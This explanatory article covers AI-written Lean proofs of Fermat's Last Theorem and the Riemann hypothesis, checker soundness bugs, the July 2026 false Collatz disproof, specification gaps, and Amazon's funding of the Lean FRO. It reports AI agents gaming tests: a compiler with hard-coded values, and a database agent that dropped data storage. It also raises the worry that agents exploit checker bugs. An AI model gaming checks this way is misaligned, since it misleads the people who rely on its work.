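In February 2026, de Moura argued in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that code written by AI needs to be proved correct. Google and Microsoft were reporting that AI wrote 25 to 30 percent of their new code, and he saw programmers accepting AI's code without reading it. He considers tests inadequate because an AI system can pass them without solving the problem. Anthropic's AI agents had recently written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, and de Moura said it contained hard-coded values to pass the tests.

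A proof covers every possible input. De Moura expects AI to make proofs practical for ordinary projects, and engineers would then spend most of their effort on specifications. To write specifications more quickly, he suggests that a person and an AI system first write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent.

De Moura's main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing data and decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, for any input smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). A faster version was still in progress when he wrote.

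This theorem is valuable, but it does not fully specify a compression program. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, without making any file smaller. The test suite and a reading of the code rule this out for the Lean version.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this objection in *The proof is in the spec*. They work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, and they agree that AI-written proofs find real bugs. But they argue that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so it does not settle whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they say, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

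A specification can also omit a requirement. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed the tests, and a proof would have exposed the problem only if someone had specified that the database must keep what users put in it.

De Moura answers part of this objection in his essay. If tests and code share a wrong assumption, the tests won't catch it. A proof forces people to state their assumptions, and he expects the wrong ones to show up as steps that nobody can prove. This works when the specification conflicts with the code or with itself. It did not help with the 19 faulty AutoCedar policies, where the policy matched the specification and both were wrong.

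AWS's experience with its Dafny authorization engine also suggests that proof is not enough to find errors in a specification. The new engine had to behave exactly like the old one, so the team wrote a specification of the old engine's behavior and proved 52 properties of it. They then ran both engines on live traffic throughout 2023 and found unusual cases that the specification had not captured. The team needed eight versions before the two engines agreed on all 10¹⁵ requests in the final sample. Few projects have an existing system that they can use as the standard for correct behavior.

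De Moura acknowledges that someone must also decide what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system. He writes that formal, public specifications do not settle such questions but let others see and audit the choices.

He also argues that a company supplying both the AI and the tool for checking it has a conflict of interest, so the tool should be open source and "controlled by no single vendor". Amazon sells AI services, including AgentCore, and was already paying de Moura's salary when it donated to the Lean FRO five months later.

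### Who pays for Lean

Cook and Shawn Bice, another AWS vice president, wrote the announcement of Amazon's donation. They call the support "substantial" and "long-term" but don't disclose the amount or the number of years, and they mention no conditions. The Simons Foundation and Alex Gerko each gave $5 million, so Amazon's gift must exceed that if it is the largest in the nonprofit's history.

The announcement gives two reasons for developing Lean outside Amazon. First, people find it easier to trust a proof if they can examine the tools behind it, so customers, auditors and regulators should be able to inspect Lean. Second, Lean becomes more useful to Amazon's engineers as outsiders add libraries, tools and proofs. Both reasons are plausible, and the second gives Amazon a commercial interest in keeping Lean open.

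Alex Gerko, the founder and chief executive of XTX Markets, gave $10 million in July 2025. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, half went to the Lean FRO to make Lean easier to use, partly by adding natural-language features. The other half went to Mathlib through the Mathlib Initiative, a new organization hosted by Renaissance Philanthropy. The Lean FRO's timeline lists a first donation in February 2026 from Harmonic, an AI startup whose products depend on Lean, but doesn't give the amount.

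Amazon's money gives it little power over whether a proof is valid, because anyone can recheck the proof with an external checker. If Amazon tried to close or weaken Lean, others could continue from the existing code.

Amazon could have more influence over what the Lean FRO builds because it is the nonprofit's largest donor and also employs its chief architect. There is no evidence that Amazon has used this influence to steer the work. But outsiders cannot judge how much the nonprofit depends on Amazon without knowing the size of the gift and its share of the nonprofit's budget.

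Amazon's priorities could also change, as Microsoft's did. Lean has several other donors, so it is less exposed than it was then, but the permanent foundation due to take over from the Lean FRO in 2028 will need its own funding.

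## AI-written proofs and the reliability of Lean's proof checker (2024 to 2026)

Language models can write mathematics that looks right but is wrong, and experts may need months to find the mistake. If a proof is written in Lean, Lean's kernel can check it regardless of who or what wrote it. AI developers have used Lean this way since before 2024, and by the end of 2026 their systems had produced proofs far too long for anyone to read. Confidence in those results depends on the kernel, and in the summer of 2026 AI systems also turned out to be good at finding bugs in it.

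### How AI systems use Lean's verdict

In the basic method, a model proposes a proof, and Lean either accepts it or returns an error. During training, acceptance serves as a reward, so the model becomes more likely to write proofs that pass. When searching for a particular proof, the model reads the error and tries again.

AlphaProof is the best-known early example of an AI system that writes Lean proofs. Google DeepMind (2024) combined a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, and had the system train itself to prove statements in Lean. Training required far more Lean problems than people had written. According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers obtained 80 million by autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean by AI. A mistranslated problem could still be useful practice, because Lean would check the answer against the problem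 as translated.

AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

By 2026, general-purpose models could do such work without special training if they had feedback from Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), a project based mainly at Google, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a theorem stated in Lean. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to the errors Lean reports.

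If that fails, the model breaks the theorem into lemmas, smaller results that together would imply it. It writes a proof that assumes the lemmas and marks each one with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Once Lean accepts this outline, proving the lemmas is enough to prove the theorem, and the system repeats the process for each lemma. It stores the lemmas it has proved so that other attempts can use them.

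LEAP solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a university competition in which the median score was 2 out of 120. Systems from Axiom and Numina had also solved all 12. Gemini on its own solved none, even with 128 attempts at each problem.

A smaller comparison tested the effect of feedback on 30 olympiad-style problems. Gemini solved 6 with 128 separate attempts per problem and no feedback, and 11 with one attempt and up to 20 revisions. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specifically for Lean, solved 3 without feedback and 2 with it, so feedback did not help every model.

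Lean also doesn't check whether a valid step is useful. LEAP normally has a language model review each outline. When Kung and colleagues removed this reviewer, the system failed on one of the hardest Putnam problems. In one case it proposed a lemma identical to the theorem it was trying to prove. Lean accepted the outline because a theorem follows from itself, and the system looped until its budget ran out.

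### From Fermat to Riemann

In August 2026, Anthropic used Claude to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. By comparison, Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, at 500,000 lines and about 20 years of human work.

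The project ran on Prove2Me, a platform built with help from DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University. The platform organizes statements into a tree linked by Lean proofs, so that many agents can work in parallel. But the result is hard for others to build on. Anthropic says in its technical report that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

Fermat's Last Theorem was already known to be true, but the next large proof settled an open question. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for months. The proof was 17 million lines long. It came with no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked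 in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

Neither AWS nor the Lean FRO built the systems that wrote these proofs. The Lean FRO supplied the kernel and tools such as Comparator, launched in June 2026. Comparator exports a proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage faulty or malicious code can do. Volunteers wrote most of Mathlib, on which the proofs depend. AWS contributed indirectly, through de Moura's work and its own donation.

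### The false disproof of July 2026

Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that very few soundness bugs had been found in Lean before 2026. He works on Lean at the Lean FRO, which has long advised users to recheck important proofs with external checkers. In slides from June 2026, the Lean FRO (2026) told users that disagreement between independent kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone".

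On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. Mathematicians have long believed this, but nobody had proved it. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's "disproof", and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker.

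The disproof was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should be unprovable in Lean and that implies every other statement. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

In his postmortem, de Moura traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel omitted a check on certain complicated data type definitions. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, and the disproof exploited both gaps. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. In *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the release note for the fix, the Lean FRO urged users who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

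Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the kernel bug, because other parts of Lean catch the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. Kumar believed the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become good enough to find such bugs.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found several more bugs in the kernel using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The Lean FRO fixed them all, and nanoda had caught every one. A second postmortem followed on 24 August, after a wider hunt for soundness bugs. Breitner recalls a short spike in such discoveries that summer, in the kernel, Lean's external checkers and other proof assistants.

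In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a false proof could also look valid without any fault in the kernel. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean handled pieces of text. The bug let a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem display the blue check marks that Lean's editor puts beside a proved theorem. These marks are enough for everyday use, according to Lean's reference manual, but they are not enough when the author of a proof may be trying to deceive the reader.

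Some people worried that AI agents would exploit such bugs instead of writing a proof. Breitner writes that he has never seen an agent try this in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

### Are stored proofs worth their cost?

The Collatz episode revived an old dispute about how proof assistants should work. Lean keeps a proof term for every theorem so that other programs can recheck the proof. Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, considers this unnecessary. He prefers an older design called LCF, and *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares it with Lean's approach.

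In an LCF-style system, theorems belong to a protected data type, and only a few trusted functions corresponding to the rules of logic can create them. Because every theorem must come from these functions, the system can discard the steps that led to it.

Five days after the false disproof appeared, Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, but that won't start when the first car breaks down.

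Paulson also objects to the size of kernels like Lean's. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining data types, including the complicated ones involved in the July bug. Isabelle's developers derived similar features from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that code cannot make the system accept a contradiction. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but says they were few.

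De Moura published a postmortem two days later that answers much of Paulson's case without mentioning him. The disproof needed two separate bugs to get past both checkers, so de Moura concludes that rechecking still works for people who keep both programs up to date. He adds that storing a proof allows the kernel to run in a separate process, where the code that built the proof cannot interfere with it.

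The evidence now favors de Moura on second checkers. Nanoda caught all the bugs that Selsam's system found, which is close to the kind of case Paulson had never seen. But Selsam was looking for bugs, so these were not false theorems that a mathematician was relying on.

De Moura's argument is weaker when someone deliberately tries to get a false proof past the checkers. Two independent programs are unlikely to have the same bug by accident, but an attacker can look for a different bug in each and combine them, as in the Collatz disproof. AI has made such bugs much easier to find.

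Paulson has the better case on the size of the kernel. The July bug was in one of the features he would have left out, and the Lean FRO is now simplifying the kernel's logic. But storing proofs did not cause that bug, because the same rules would have been just as risky in a kernel that discarded its proofs.

Paulson recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4 to people who care most about soundness. He also recommends Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct, which he calls "the ultimate". By then, Breitner was trying to do something similar for Lean.

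### Checkers with proofs of their own

Lean 4.35, announced in October 2026, made rechecking much easier. The command `lake check` exports a project's proofs and runs the official kernel on them in a sandbox, apart from the rest of Lean. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

Two of the four, nanoda and lean4lean, are older. Lean4lean is Mario Carneiro's long-running attempt to build a checker and prove it correct. It copied the official kernel's handling of data types, which the proof did not yet cover, and had the same bug in July. The other two, con-leche and con-ron, were new. De Moura calls con-leche the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent.

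Breitner began the work that led to con-leche on 30 July, while on leave before the birth of his first child. He first asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. That version could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because it was too slow. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude then wrote con-leche's checker and a single proof that covers everything the checker could accept.

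The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and its terms as members of those sets. If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, such an interpretation exists for all of them. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

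The guarantee still depends on three assumptions. The first is that the set theory behind the interpretation is consistent. Hales notes that translating a type theory like Lean's into set theory requires a hierarchy of extremely large sets in addition to the standard axioms. The second is that the official kernel checked con-leche's proof correctly. The third is that Lean's compiler and the supporting code that runs with every Lean program introduced no error when they turned con-leche into a working program.

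Con-ron addresses this last risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron depends on the Rust compiler and Aeneas rather than on Lean's compiler. A compiler bug would have to affect both programs in the same way to get a false proof past them, which de Moura considers very unlikely. Con-ron still relies on the assumption about set theory.

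Volunteers used both checkers on the Riemann proof a month after the checkers' release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked the 17 million lines in about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers in different programming languages then accepted it. The export is only data, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected these checks. Paulson's comparison with a spare car leaves out this practical advantage of stored proofs.

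Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that nanoda found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems the proof depends on. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the argument with AI help. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still assumes 13 hypotheses without proving them, so mathematicians have a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis but do not yet understand why it is true.

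### The problem of scale

Paulson's complaint about the burden of stored proofs becomes more serious as projects grow. Tau Ceti, an AI-written library launched in July 2026, had passed 3 million lines by October, more than Mathlib's 2.5 million. A project on a theorem in information theory had passed 50 million lines. De Moura reports proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines.

He acknowledges that the current method of exporting a whole project and rechecking it does not work at that size. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on checkers that would recheck only what has changed. Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

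AI may also be able to shorten its proofs. Five days after the Riemann proof appeared, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. According to Rubinstein, it proves the same theorems and passed all six kernels in five hours.

### What no kernel can check

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant, no matter how many kernels accept the proof. Failed attempts at a proof would expose a false statement, like the misstated Fermat's Last Theorem from Xena, but not a provable statement that differs from what the author intended.

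This was a minor concern for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted long before the proof existed. Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

Other AI results have had less scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found about 38 cases, or 13 percent, where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code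 proved its main theorem.

Even when the Lean statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore verified the theorem but did not check the proof that the user had supplied.

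Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They argue that the written proof needs the same review as any other because the Lean code follows a different argument, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

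Checking a theorem's statement becomes harder when AI systems write the definitions as well as the proofs. Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, many for objects that Mathlib does not yet include. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully. He says the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.
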